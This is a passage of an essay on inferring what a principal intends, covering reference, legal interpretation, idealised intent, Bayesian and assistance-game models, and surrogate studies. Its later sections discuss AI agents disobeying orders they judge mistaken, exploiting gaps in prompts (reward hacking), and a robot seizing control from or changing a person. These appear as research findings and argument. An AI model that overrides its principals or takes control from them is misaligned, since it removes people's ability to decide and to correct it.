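Speaks thinks this is too strict and gives the example of a carnival game. A player pays to choose from many plastic balls, one of which contains $100. The player points at number 58 and says "That ball", intending to choose the ball they are pointing at. They also intend to choose the winning ball, which turns out to be number 113. These intentions conflict, but the player has plainly chosen number 58. Michaelson changes the Carnap case to make a similar point. Suppose Kaplan wrongly believes that Carnap had a disastrous career in politics, and says that the picture shows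 one of the worst politicians of the century. Since the picture is of Agnew, what Kaplan says seems to be true, if only by luck. It couldn't be true if his "that" referred to nothing.

Michaelson also doubts that all reasonable hearers would understand a remark the same way. Several dogs are catching frisbees in a park, and someone says, "That dog is excellent at catching frisbees," meaning Champ, the best of them. A hearer who looks around will pick out Champ. An equally reasonable hearer who is absorbed in watching Rover may think the remark is about Rover. The objection also applies to attributed purpose, which depends on what we suppose the reasonable person has noticed.

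Speaks describes King's later proposal for ranking the intentions. Kaplan first intends to refer to the picture of Carnap. Because he believes it is behind him, he then intends to refer to the picture he is pointing at. This last intention, the one closest to the words, is the "controlling" one and fixes the reference. The proposal gives a plausible result for both the picture and the carnival ball, but Speaks finds a counterexample in which a student only pretends to be asleep in a lecture. If I say "Somebody wake that student up", my last intention may be to refer to the sleeping student near where I am pointing. No student there is asleep, yet I have clearly referred to the one who is pretending.

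Michaelson's own solution is that choosing a word publicly commits the speaker in a certain way, and only intentions that fit this commitment count. In *Intentionalism out of control*, Pavese and Radulescu go further and argue that a speaker can refer to something without intending to.

On King's later view, the most specific intention takes precedence, but Fred's friend had good reason to follow the more general one. These answers are compatible because they settle different matters. The carnival player has to accept ball 58, since otherwise every loser could claim the prize by saying they had intended the winning ball. Fred's friend is trying to help him and has no reason to hold him to his words.

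Suppose Kaplan asks an assistant to pack "that picture" for an exhibition about Carnap. Even if the words refer to the picture of Agnew, it would be silly to pack it without comment. An intentionalist and a purposivist would both look for the picture of Carnap, the purposivist because a reasonable lender would want to send something relevant. The assistant can settle the matter with a short question, but only if it notices that something is wrong. If Kaplan doesn't mention the exhibition and the assistant has never seen the old picture, an assistant following either approach will send the picture of Agnew. An AI agent faces the same risk when its principal writes "Cancel this one" and attaches the wrong invoice. The agent can spot the mistake only if it has some idea of what she thinks she has attached.

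### Two aims that conflict

The restaurant owner asks her agent to order enough salmon for a wedding party on Saturday and to keep the week's spending on fish under $300. Enough salmon for the party costs at least $400. She has two aims and can't achieve both, unlike Fred, who chose a bad means to a single aim.

An intentionalist looks for evidence of which aim matters more to her. If she has gone over budget for every previous wedding, she will probably do so again. But she may never have ranked the two aims, in which case the agent has no ranking to discover. A purposivist can still give an answer, because a reasonable owner would hardly leave wedding guests hungry to save $100. That answer will be wrong if, for example, her bank refuses any payment that takes her over $300. Reasonable owners may also rank the two aims differently when the sums are closer.

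Asking her works well here. Her reply may be a decision she makes on the spot rather than a report of what she intended all along, but the decision is hers to make. Asking doesn't resolve a few contradictions. Yudkowsky describes someone who wouldn't want a banana if they got one, but would complain if they didn't. If an agent asks this person whether they want a banana, they will answer but still be unhappy with the result.

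### No intent on the point

An intention that an interpreter can't discover is different from one that never existed. In *A Response to Professor Manning*, Nelson (2005) draws this distinction for legislatures, whose members he thinks sometimes do share an understanding of what a statute means, even if judges have trouble discovering it. But courts also face questions that no member had in mind. More evidence could help an interpreter only when the intention exists.

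Missing intent is often harmless. 3:16am's *Jeffrey King and Felicitous Underspecifications* quotes King's account of remarks that work well even though one of their expressions has several possible meanings in context and no single one. If the owner waves at one end of the dining room and says "Put the flowers over there", she may not have a particular table in mind, and an agent that asked which one she meant would only annoy her.

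Other gaps have consequences and leave a strict intentionalist with no intent to follow. A purposivist can fill them with whatever a reasonable person would have chosen. In *Statutory Default Rules*, Elhauge (2008) takes a different approach, arguing that a judge can remain the legislature's "honest agent" even after its instructions run out. Lawyers commonly assume that a judge acts as an agent only while the instructions are clear, and must then rely on the judge's own view of what would be best.

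The model comes from contract law. If a contract doesn't say when the buyer must pay, payment is due on delivery. Courts adopt this rule because they believe most parties would want it, without claiming that these two parties intended it. For statutes, Elhauge asks what the legislature would have enacted if it had considered the question, given vetoes, powerful committees and everything else that affects which laws can pass. The judge's own politics shouldn't influence the answer.

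Elhauge's main default is to estimate what the author would prefer, but this doesn't always mean choosing the most likely preference. Suppose a statute has three plausible readings, with a 40 per cent chance that the legislature would prefer the right-wing one, 35 per cent the left-wing one and 25 per cent the moderate one. Elhauge still recommends the moderate reading, because it minimises expected dissatisfaction.

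To see why, suppose that a court's reading causes one unit of dissatisfaction if it is next to the one the legislature would have preferred, and two if it is at the opposite end. The expected dissatisfaction is 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 1, or 0.95, for the right-wing reading and 0.40 × 2 + 0.25 × 1, or 1.05, for the left-wing reading. It is lowest for the moderate reading, at 0.40 + 0.35, or 0.75, because that reading is never more than one step from the preferred one.

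The argument depends on a compromise being better than getting the intent completely wrong. An agent that is unsure how much salmon to order can sensibly pick a middling amount, but if it can't tell whether the owner wants to cancel the food or the flowers, it gains nothing by cancelling half of each.

Elhauge's second default is for the court to choose the reading most likely to provoke a correction from the legislature, even if that reading is probably not what the legislature wants. The court does this only when its estimate of the legislature's preferences is weak and one reading is much more likely than the other to provoke a correction. Elhauge's example is *Hamdan*, in which the US Supreme Court read statutes in favour of prisoners at Guantanamo Bay. The prisoners had no political influence, so Congress was likely to respond if it disagreed. It did, with a new statute that made its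 wishes clear. If the court had ruled against the prisoners, nobody with much power would have pressed for a correction, even if Congress had disagreed with the ruling.

Suppose the owner tells her AI agent to sign up for a year of flour deliveries, and has never thought about whether the contract should renew automatically. Suppose also that 55 per cent of owners in her position would want it to renew. If it renews and she doesn't want it to, there is only a 10 per cent chance that she will notice, because the payments are small. If it lapses and she wanted it to continue, the chance is 80 per cent, because the flour stops coming. Renewal therefore leaves her with an uncorrected arrangement she doesn't want 40.5 per cent of the time (0.45 × 0.9), while letting the contract lapse does so only 11 per cent of the time (0.55 × 0.2). The less popular option leaves far fewer lasting mistakes,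 though some owners will go without flour for some days.

The court needs this indirect method because it can't ask Congress a question, but the agent could message her before the contract ends. So a default that prompts her to speak is most useful when she doesn't reply or when a question is too minor to interrupt her. It is safe only if she can easily reverse the result.

Her silence may not show that she is content, either. According to *Optimal Defaults in Consumer Markets*, consumers may keep a bad default on a technical matter they rarely encounter, because they know little about the rule and have only a rough idea of what they want. Asking them may not help much for the same reason. If someone has no view about arbitration, their answer to "Do you accept arbitration?" may be little better than a guess. An agent could explain what the clause would mean for them, or choose a sensible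 term and tell them it made the choice itself.

An intentionalist can accept much of this. When the owner has no intention about renewal, the agent can still consider what she in particular would probably prefer, given how she runs her restaurant. A purposivist would instead choose what a reasonable owner would choose, even after learning that this owner hates automatic payments.

### The resignation email

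At one in the morning, a user tells her agent to email her boss that she is resigning. Her records show that she has dictated three such emails before, cancelled each one at the last minute, and written to a friend the next day that she was glad she had. She clearly wants to resign at that moment, but the agent has good reason to predict that she will change her mind by morning.

An intentionalist who looks only at the instruction would send the resignation email. The law of agency also supports sending it, because it favours a principal's present wishes even when the agent knows the principal tends to regret instructions. A purposivist first has to decide how calm to assume the reasonable person is. Someone who had carefully decided to leave would want the email sent, but a prudent person might never resign at one in the morning. Asking her doesn't settle the matter, because she will say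 yes tonight and no tomorrow, and the agent has to decide which answer should count for more.

### What she would want on reflection

One way to choose between them is to use her idealised intent, which is what she would want if she were better informed and more reflective. Philosophers developed this idea in theories of what is good for someone, often called informed-preference theories. Richard Brandt asked which of a person's desires would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of the person would want their actual self to want.

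Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition applies a similar idea to humankind. It is roughly what we would wish if we knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people we want to be, and had developed further together. Only wishes on which people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree would count. Yudkowsky proposed it in 2004 as a starting point from which a superintelligent AI could work out what we would want it to do. Although he did not propose it as a way to interpret everyday instructions, it contains a useful measure of how far an idealisation departs from the actual person.

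Yudkowsky calls this measure "distance". Fred's wish for box B is a short distance from his request, because he would agree as soon as someone explained where the diamond was. He would accept a medium-distance wish only after long education and argument. His present self would find a long-distance wish incomprehensible.

In an example of medium distance, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped, but Fred has invented this justification because he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and if his hatred faded, he would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of what Fred wants in the extrapolated sense. This conclusion relies on Fred's own moral beliefs, whereas a purposivist would appeal to those of a reasonable person.

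One objection is that different idealisations give different answers. Yudkowsky gives several reasons why it is wrong to simply hand Fred box A: he will be disappointed, he will look back and wish he had chosen box B, he really wanted the box with the diamond in it, and he would have chosen box B if he had known the truth. In Fred's case, these all lead to the same conclusion. But suppose box A contains a convincing glass imitation and Fred never has it tested. He won't be disappointed or regret his choice, but he still wanted a real diamond and would have chosen differently if he had known. An idealisation based on predicted regret would let him keep box A, while one based on better information would not.

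Brandt's and Railton's versions can also give different results. A fully informed Fred has no desire to look inside the boxes, because he already knows what they contain, but he would want the real Fred to look. An agent that copied the informed Fred's choices would therefore act differently from one that took his advice.

The answers diverge more as the idealisation grows. In another example, Yudkowsky considers how Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, would want someone to program one. Fred would need years of study to answer, and his answer might depend on how those years went. Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different stable end points, though they might also converge.

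Yudkowsky replies that an AI should act only where the answers agree. According to a comment quoted in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an AI facing several possible end points should keep acceptable options open rather than choose among them itself. In the original proposal, a young AI that finds a person's wishes too chaotic to extrapolate leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or shuts down safely.

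This reply works well in simple cases. Any plausible idealisation of the restaurant owner would know that her restaurant is fully booked on Friday, and would keep the food. Different idealisations might well disagree about whether she would be happier selling the restaurant, so the agent should do nothing about that. But an agent can't always keep every option open. If the wholesaler needs an answer by noon, leaving the order alone means accepting the food.

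### Whether this is paternalistic

The other main objection is that acting on a forecast of someone's better judgement is paternalistic. Even if the agent is right that the user will regret resigning, the decision to resign is hers. The forecast may also be wrong, and she may struggle to prove this to an agent that treats her protests as further signs of poor judgement.

Yudkowsky largely agrees with this objection when one person is helping another. He thinks a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering in each other's lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it".

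Someone who wants to correct people's choices also needs to know which choices to correct. *Which Way to Nudge* observes that arguments for nudging, which means steering people towards an option without removing the others, often fail because they don't establish which option people should be nudged towards. Its example is a state that must decide whether drivers get limited or full insurance by default. If most drivers keep whichever policy they start with, their choices don't show which one they would prefer on reflection. An agent that tries to learn a person's better judgement from their behaviour has a similar problem, because behaviour alone may not show which choices were mistakes.

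Defenders of idealised intent reply that telling Fred where the diamond is gives him what he needs to exercise his judgement, and so does not override it. They add that a friend who kept quiet out of respect for his choice would treat him worse. An agent can therefore use idealised intent to decide what to tell someone, while leaving the decision to them.

Another reply is that the person may have asked for the restraint. If the user told her agent last month never to send a resignation written after midnight, the agent is following an intention she actually had when it holds the email. She can presumably withdraw that instruction, but the agent may reasonably wait until morning before letting her, since she gave it to protect herself from orders like tonight's.

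Yudkowsky also argues that the rule for friends may be too weak for a very powerful AI. Suppose a genie explains to Fred that his wish is dangerous, and Fred angrily tells it to stop talking back. The genie then grants the wish, which kills him. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between giving Fred such a genie and shooting him. This is a strong argument for refusing some orders, especially when they would also endanger other people. But it doesn't show that the agent should pretend Fred asked for something else, or grant a different wish instead.

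Yudkowsky's proposal makes a similar distinction by giving our distant, wiser selves more power to stop an action than to demand one. Suppose those selves would probably value cheesecake hugely, for reasons we can't understand. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it may be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. The less a person would understand the idealised wish, the more cautious an agent should be about actively pursuing it.

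This suggests that if the user has given no earlier instruction about resignation emails, the agent can remind her of the other three and offer to send this one at eight. Waiting a few hours does her little harm and leaves her free to resign. But if she still wants the email to go now after hearing the reminder, the agent should send it.

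## Formal models of inferring what a person wants

Most requests are easier to handle than a resignation email dictated at one in the morning, because the person has only left something out and the agent has to work out what she would have said. Probability theory describes exactly how the agent can start from what people generally want and adjust as it learns about her.

### The reasonable person as a prior

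Suppose a user asks her agent to book a hotel near a conference but doesn't mention a price. Typical users want to pay about $120, with a standard deviation of $20, so about two-thirds want to pay between $100 and $140. The agent also finds that this user booked a hotel for $60 last spring. A single booking is weak evidence, because the hotel may have had a sale or her first choice may have been full, so the agent treats it as a noisy cue with a standard deviation of $30.

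Bayes' rule determines how far the agent should move from the typical price (its "prior") towards the cue. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, the weight on the cue is the variance of the prior divided by the sum of the two variances. A variance is the square of a standard deviation, so the weight here is 400/(400 + 900), or about 0.31. The cue is $60 below the typical price, so the agent lowers its estimate by about $18.50, to about $101.50.

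Suppose the agent finds four such bookings, averaging $60. If their errors are independent, the variance of the average is 900/4, or 225. The weight on the cues rises to 400/(400 + 225), or 0.64, and the estimate falls to about $82. If she made all four bookings during the same sale, the agent would learn little more from them than from one.

This is how an intentionalist can use the reasonable person as evidence. A purposivist who treats $120 as the standard keeps that figure no matter how many cheap hotels this user has booked.

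Some recent systems for personalising AI use this method. As *Agentic-Priors* (2026) explains, before a system has seen any of a user's choices, its estimate of her preferences comes entirely from the prior. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes a system that also learns from the population which preferences tend to go together. If people who want cheap hotels usually want cheap flights too, a user's answer about hotels can help the agent predict which flights she wants.

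A simple bell curve treats unusual people as almost impossible, which can make the agent slow to adapt to them. The method in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) therefore reserves part of the prior for users unlike any seen so far. Suppose the hotel agent assumes that one user in ten belongs to a more varied group, whose preferred prices also centre on $120 but have a standard deviation of $60. After the four cheap bookings, the probability that this user is in that group rises from 10 to about 33 per cent, and the agent's estimate of the user's preferred price falls to about $76 instead of $82.

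The same system checks whether the population is a good guide to a new user. The population model chooses what to ask that user only while it predicts earlier users' choices better than a model that learns about each user from scratch. Without this check, an agent may rely on its prior for too long. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) reports that Claude kept to the contextually plausible reading of an instruction 92.4 per cent of the time even when feedback suggested this reading was probably wrong.

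### When a question is worth its cost

The agent could also ask the user what she wants to pay. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for when to ask, based on decision theory from the 1960s. The agent works out how well its best action would turn out, on average, if it acted now. It then does the same for each answer the user might give and averages the results, weighted by how likely each answer is. The value of the question is the second average minus the first, and the agent should ask only if this is greater than the burden of interrupting her.

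The agent is 84 per cent sure the restaurant owner wants to cancel her flowers. Suppose that wrongly cancelling the flowers would waste $300 of food, and wrongly cancelling the food would cost her $900 in lost business. If the agent has to act now, it should cancel the flowers, with an expected loss of 0.16 × $300, or $48. A clear reply would remove that loss, so asking her is worth $48, which is surely more than the trouble of typing one word. But if the agent were equally sure which of two brands of napkin she wanted, and a mistake would cost her $2, asking would be worth only 32 cents.

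A rule such as "ask whenever you are less than 90 per cent sure" would give the wrong result for the napkins and on the owner's first day. On that day, the agent knows only that nineteen out of twenty owners would mean the food. It is 95 per cent sure, so under this rule it would not ask, but the 5 per cent chance of losing $900 makes the question worth $45.

A question is useful only if some answer would change what the agent does. If only one hotel near the conference has a room, the agent has no reason to ask about price. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the question about the table is probably more useful.

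M R and colleagues trained a small language model to choose such questions. They took detailed descriptions of images, hid some of the details, and rewarded the model for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. In 456 sessions with 76 people, the model helped participants match a reference image significantly better, with fewer questions and in less time. Dong and colleagues tested their rule on tasks that included guessing animals, diagnosing illnesses and recommending flights. It did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

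Sometimes an agent can learn as much by acting as by asking. If the hotel allows free cancellation, the agent can book a room for $82 and let the user object. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, include such corrections in the calculation. Their agent asked fewer questions when simulated users could correct its answers. On household cooking tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the simulated users' hidden preferences. A model that other researchers had trained for the task satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions.

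Language models don't seem to make this calculation unprompted. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models generally asked for less clarification when given more time to think, apparently because they used that time to compose a better answer. Developers can train a model to account for a penalty for asking. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave an assistant this penalty as a number, and it learned to adapt to penalties it had not seen in training.

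All of this depends on whether the agent's probabilities are roughly right. If it were 99.9 per cent sure that the owner meant the food, it would value the question at 90 cents and might never discover her habit.

The calculation also assumes that the agent is trying to satisfy this particular user. If the agent is aiming for the price a reasonable user would want, her answer provides no information about that price, so the question has zero value under the formula unless the agent treats her answer as a new instruction.

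### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a formal model whose target is what the person actually wants. Researchers now usually call this model an assistance game. Inverse reinforcement learning, an older method, infers a person's goals from their behaviour as though the person were alone. An assistance game instead has two players, a human and a robot, who act in the same world and receive the same reward.

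That reward depends on a quantity called θ (theta), which represents what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a prior over its possible values and learns more by watching her act. The robot's payoff is the human's actual reward, so it has a reason to learn and she has a reason to teach. It learns her tastes without adopting them, so a robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should learn to make coffee for her, not to want coffee itself.

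In one example, the human wants some mixture of paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.51, so she slightly prefers paperclips. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.02 to her, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that expects her to behave this way learns only that θ is above one half. If it first considered every value equally likely, its best estimate is now 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 45.9 to her, whereas 50 of each would have been worth 50.

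She does better by making one of each if the robot takes this to mean that she has no strong preference. She gives up 0.02 to give the robot information worth about 4. Behaving as if nobody were watching is not always the best way to show someone what you want, and a robot that assumes people always act this way will sometimes misread a person who is trying to teach it.

The human in this model also knows the robot's prior, so she can focus on explaining where she differs from what the robot would otherwise assume. A restaurant owner might write "the Friday delivery" to mean the flowers, while her agent takes it to mean the food. They misunderstand each other partly because she doesn't know what the agent thinks a typical owner would mean. If she had known, she would have written "flowers". An agent can reduce this problem by telling its principal what it will assume if she says nothing.

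The model's most questionable assumption is that the human knows θ. This is more plausible for the owner who means the flowers than for someone who has no view about automatic renewal. The model also does not specify whether θ covers only what the human wants from the current task or everything she wants from life.

For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a much faster way to compute the best strategies and removed the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. Even so, according to *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), earlier studies typically had around ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons or gemstones on a small grid.

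Laidlaw and colleagues built a version of the computer game Minecraft in which a person builds a house and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The game has more than 10^400 possible goals. A standard learning method failed because early in training the assistant was usually wrong about where blocks should go, so it learned to build almost nothing. Their method trains a neural network to predict the goal and the person's next action, then uses these predictions to plan. With a simulated human, this assistant built about a quarter of the house and cut the human's actions from about 245 to 179.

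Real players rated the assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for one that imitated a human helper's moves and 4.0 for an expert human. The assistant also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks. General knowledge of houses is enough to start digging a foundation, but the final decorations require information about this particular house.

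The assistant still needed a model of how people behave. Models that assumed players would make almost no mistakes in pursuing their goals were bad at predicting real players and built houses much faster than they did. The best results came from combining planning with imitation of five people the researchers had recorded. So the assistant's target was each player's own house, but it interpreted that player's moves using assumptions about how people usually play.

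Laidlaw and colleagues suggested training language models in the same way, with chat messages as the moves and a written task description as the hidden goal. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have since adapted assistance games to language agents, though their agent reasons about the game as it works and needs no extra training.

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a human and an assistant who play many rounds while the human's preferences change, and who must learn what each other's actions mean as they play. The paper gives the first efficient methods proven to earn the players, over time, at least about 63 per cent of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. This is a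 worst-case result, and an assistant that already shares a language with its user has much less to learn. But it shows that two players can want the same thing and still find it hard to understand each other.

### A stated objective as evidence

People also tell machines what they want by writing down an objective. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that a robot should treat this objective as evidence of what its designer wants, not as the definition.

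"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so her objective doesn't mention lava. A robot that follows the objective literally may drive straight through lava. A better robot would notice that she wrote the objective for an environment without lava, where it would have led to the same behaviour whether or not she minded lava. The objective therefore gives no information about whether she minds it, so the robot should be cautious.

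The formula behind this gives the probability that a designer with certain true aims would write a particular objective. Let w be the weights she really puts on features such as grass and speed, v the weights she writes down, and M the environment she has in mind. Then:

P(v | w, M) ∝ exp(β × E[w · φ(ξ)]), where the robot chooses ξ by pursuing v in M

Here ξ is the path the robot takes, φ(ξ) is the amount of each feature in the path, and w · φ(ξ) is the path's true value to the designer. E is the average over the paths the robot might take. The designer is therefore more likely to write an objective that would produce good results, by her own standards, in the environment she has in mind. β measures how good she is at choosing such an objective. If β is zero, her objective gives no information about her aims, and if it is very large, she almost always writes the best one available.

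The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer w from v. Because no path in M contains lava, the weight on lava doesn't affect the probability that Alice would write v, so the robot's belief about that weight doesn't change. It can then rely on what designers generally want, ask Alice, or take a path that would be acceptable on any plausible view of her aims. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues favour caution and have the robot avoid the lava.

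The order "Buy no more horses" has the same gap. If the owner gave it when the stables were full, it is no evidence of what the owner would want once they are half empty. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies a similar idea to instructions for AI agents. It describes a prompt as an incomplete version of what the user has in mind. She may, for example, have considered and rejected options without mentioning them. An agent that satisfies the prompt but violates her intent is exploiting this gap, just as a badly trained robot exploits a gap in its objective.

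Like Hart and Sacks's presumption that legislators are reasonable people pursuing reasonable purposes, inverse reward design assumes a fairly competent author. But it uses this assumption to discover what Alice in particular wanted, and the parameter β sets how much to trust the assumption.

Later researchers have tried to avoid depending on one interpretation of the objective. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains an agent to do well across a set of objectives that are sufficiently correlated with the true one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the written objective and uses people's comparisons of example behaviour to correct it only where it gives bad behaviour a high score. In its tests, this worked much better than discarding the objective and learning what people wanted from their comparisons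 alone, which is a good reason to take even a flawed instruction seriously.

### When inference beats obedience

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines whether an agent that can infer what someone wants should ever disobey a clear order. It compares a robot that always obeys with one that estimates the person's preferences from every order so far and then does whatever seems best.

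In Milli and colleagues' model, the person knows what she wants but sometimes gives a poor order. The better an action is for her, the more likely she is to order it, so serious mistakes are rarer than small ones. They proved that, if the robot's model of her is correct, the best possible robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. The two do equally well only if they always act alike, which happens only if she never makes a mistake.

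The reason is the same as in the hotel example, where the agent learned more from four bookings than from one. Each order reflects both her preferences and a random error. Over many orders the errors tend to cancel out, and the robot can recognise an order that doesn't fit. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by ignoring mistaken orders, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants.

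The advantage can disappear if the model is wrong. Suppose the restaurant owner's agent assumes she cares only about the price and freshness of her flowers, when she also likes to buy from her brother. Her orders from his more expensive shop look like mistakes, so the agent keeps overriding them. In simulations, robots whose models were missing relevant features sometimes did worse than a robot that simply obeyed. Including irrelevant features did much less harm. An agent that considered whether she cared about the colour of the delivery van would eventually learn that she didn't, and would obey her more often in the meantime.

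This result counts against building an agent around a fixed model of the reasonable person. Such a model includes what most people care about but omits concerns particular to the principal, and that kind of omission can make an agent that infers what the principal wants do worse than one that simply obeys.

Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for the robot to detect when its model is missing something the person cares about. A robot that estimates preferences by choosing those that best explain the orders should nearly always agree with the first order it receives, because it has no earlier evidence to the contrary. So the robot can obey for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and check whether it would have agreed with each order had that order come first. If it would often have disagreed, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. They conclude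 that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

The theorem supports disobedience less strongly than it may appear to. It measures success only by how much the person likes the results, so it places no value on her making her own decisions. The robot in the model also can't communicate with her. An agent that thinks the owner has ordered the wrong flowers can tell her so, which gets most of the benefit of its inference without overriding her. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) discusses machines that deliberately refuse commands, such as a robot guide dog that refuses to "go" at a crossing. It assumes that the person giving the command should be able to override the machine's objection, much as a principal can under the law of agency.

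### Telling goals from mistakes

To dismiss an order as a mistake, an agent has to know what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that an agent can't learn this from behaviour alone.

One formal model describes a person using a reward function, which is what she wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases. An observer sees only her behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

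A user who always books hotels for about $60 may want cheap hotels and be good at finding them. She may also want nothing in particular and book out of habit, or want expensive hotels and always do the opposite of what would satisfy her. All three explanations can predict the same bookings, in every city and at every price, so more observations won't show which is right. Without further assumptions, whatever the agent does, her true goal might be one for which the agent's loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

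Preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy in science, does not solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce an explanation. The explanation that a person wants to do exactly what she does is very short once we have described her behaviour. The explanation most people would accept is much longer, because it has to account for her biases in detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. An explanation in which her goals are the exact opposite of her real ones, and she systematically fails to achieve them, is about as simple as the true one.

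Asking her doesn't avoid the problem in principle, because her answers are also behaviour. If she says she likes cheap hotels, the agent still has to assume that people who say such things usually mean them. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this "normative", because they concern what she is likely to want and what counts as roughly rational conduct. The agent can't get them from observation. People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

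An agent therefore needs some idea of what is reasonable to infer someone's actual intent, so every intent it infers depends partly on its own assumptions. No number of bookings can show whether the user is pursuing what she wants or avoiding it. This is a deeper dependence than using the typical hotel price of $120 as a prior, which enough bookings will outweigh.

That is a limited concession to purposivism. To learn that the owner means the flowers, her agent has to assume that she uses words fairly consistently and usually tries to get what she wants. It doesn't have to assume that she wants what most owners want. The assumptions connect her behaviour to her aims, but can leave almost entirely open what those aims are.

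The choice of assumptions matters most when a person is confused. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behaviour doesn't uniquely determine a person's preferences, beliefs and patience together. With ten possible situations and three actions in each, its formula gives 321 unknowns and only 20 independent facts about behaviour to determine them. One common way to reduce the unknowns is to assume that people's beliefs about the world are accurate. If the restaurant owner cancels her food because she wrongly thinks she is closed on Friday, an agent that makes this assumption will conclude that she wants customers but no food to serve them.

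A person's preferences are also hard to infer while she is still learning what they are. Someone new to a city may book several bad hotels before finding the kind she likes, and an agent that treats every booking as a considered choice will misjudge what she wants. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) instead assume that the person's choices improve over time in one of two specified ways. They prove that some methods can then recover her preferences, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

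Armstrong and Mindermann also warn that if a robot may ignore an irrational person's orders because it knows what she really wants, it can often serve those wants even better by taking control away from her, or by changing her so that she acts more rationally. Their model doesn't rule this out because, as they admit, it has no concept of self-determination, which has to be added as a further assumption. For an agent acting on a principal's behalf, the obvious assumption is that she wants to keep making her own decisions unless she has said otherwise.

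## Experiments and surveys on recovering another person's intent

The formal models describe how an agent could learn what a particular person wants, but they don't show how often real interpreters succeed. Measuring that requires a record, unseen by the interpreter, of what the person wanted. Medical researchers have collected many such records, because doctors often have to treat people who can no longer say what they want.

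### Relatives who predict a patient's choices

When American patients lose the capacity to decide and haven't chosen anyone to decide for them, doctors in most states turn to a close relative, called the surrogate. Under a standard known as substituted judgment, the surrogate must try to make the decision the patient would have made, even if a reasonable patient would choose differently.

An unconscious patient can't say whether a surrogate has judged their wishes correctly, so researchers describe imaginary emergencies to people who can still answer, and separately ask each person's surrogate to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) quotes a typical scenario. A stroke has left you in a coma, you can't breathe without a machine, and after a few months the doctor thinks you are unlikely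 to wake. If your heart stopped, would you want the doctor to try to revive you?

The three researchers had reviewed 16 studies of this kind the year before. The studies covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, 151 scenarios and 19,526 predictions. About 68 per cent of the surrogates' predictions were correct.

*Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* gives more figures from the same review. Surrogates were right 79 per cent of the time about treatment in the patient's current state of health, but only 58 per cent about treatment after the onset of dementia. Results also vary widely between studies. In the dementia research covered by *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, the median study found 71 per cent agreement, with a range from 33 to 100 per cent.

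The 2006 review found that surrogates predicted no better when the patient had picked them or when the two had talked about treatment. Several studies found that doctors predicted even less accurately than surrogates. In *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, the only apparent effect of such talks was that surrogates became less likely to answer "I don't know", which would suggest that the talks make surrogates more willing to guess but no more accurate.

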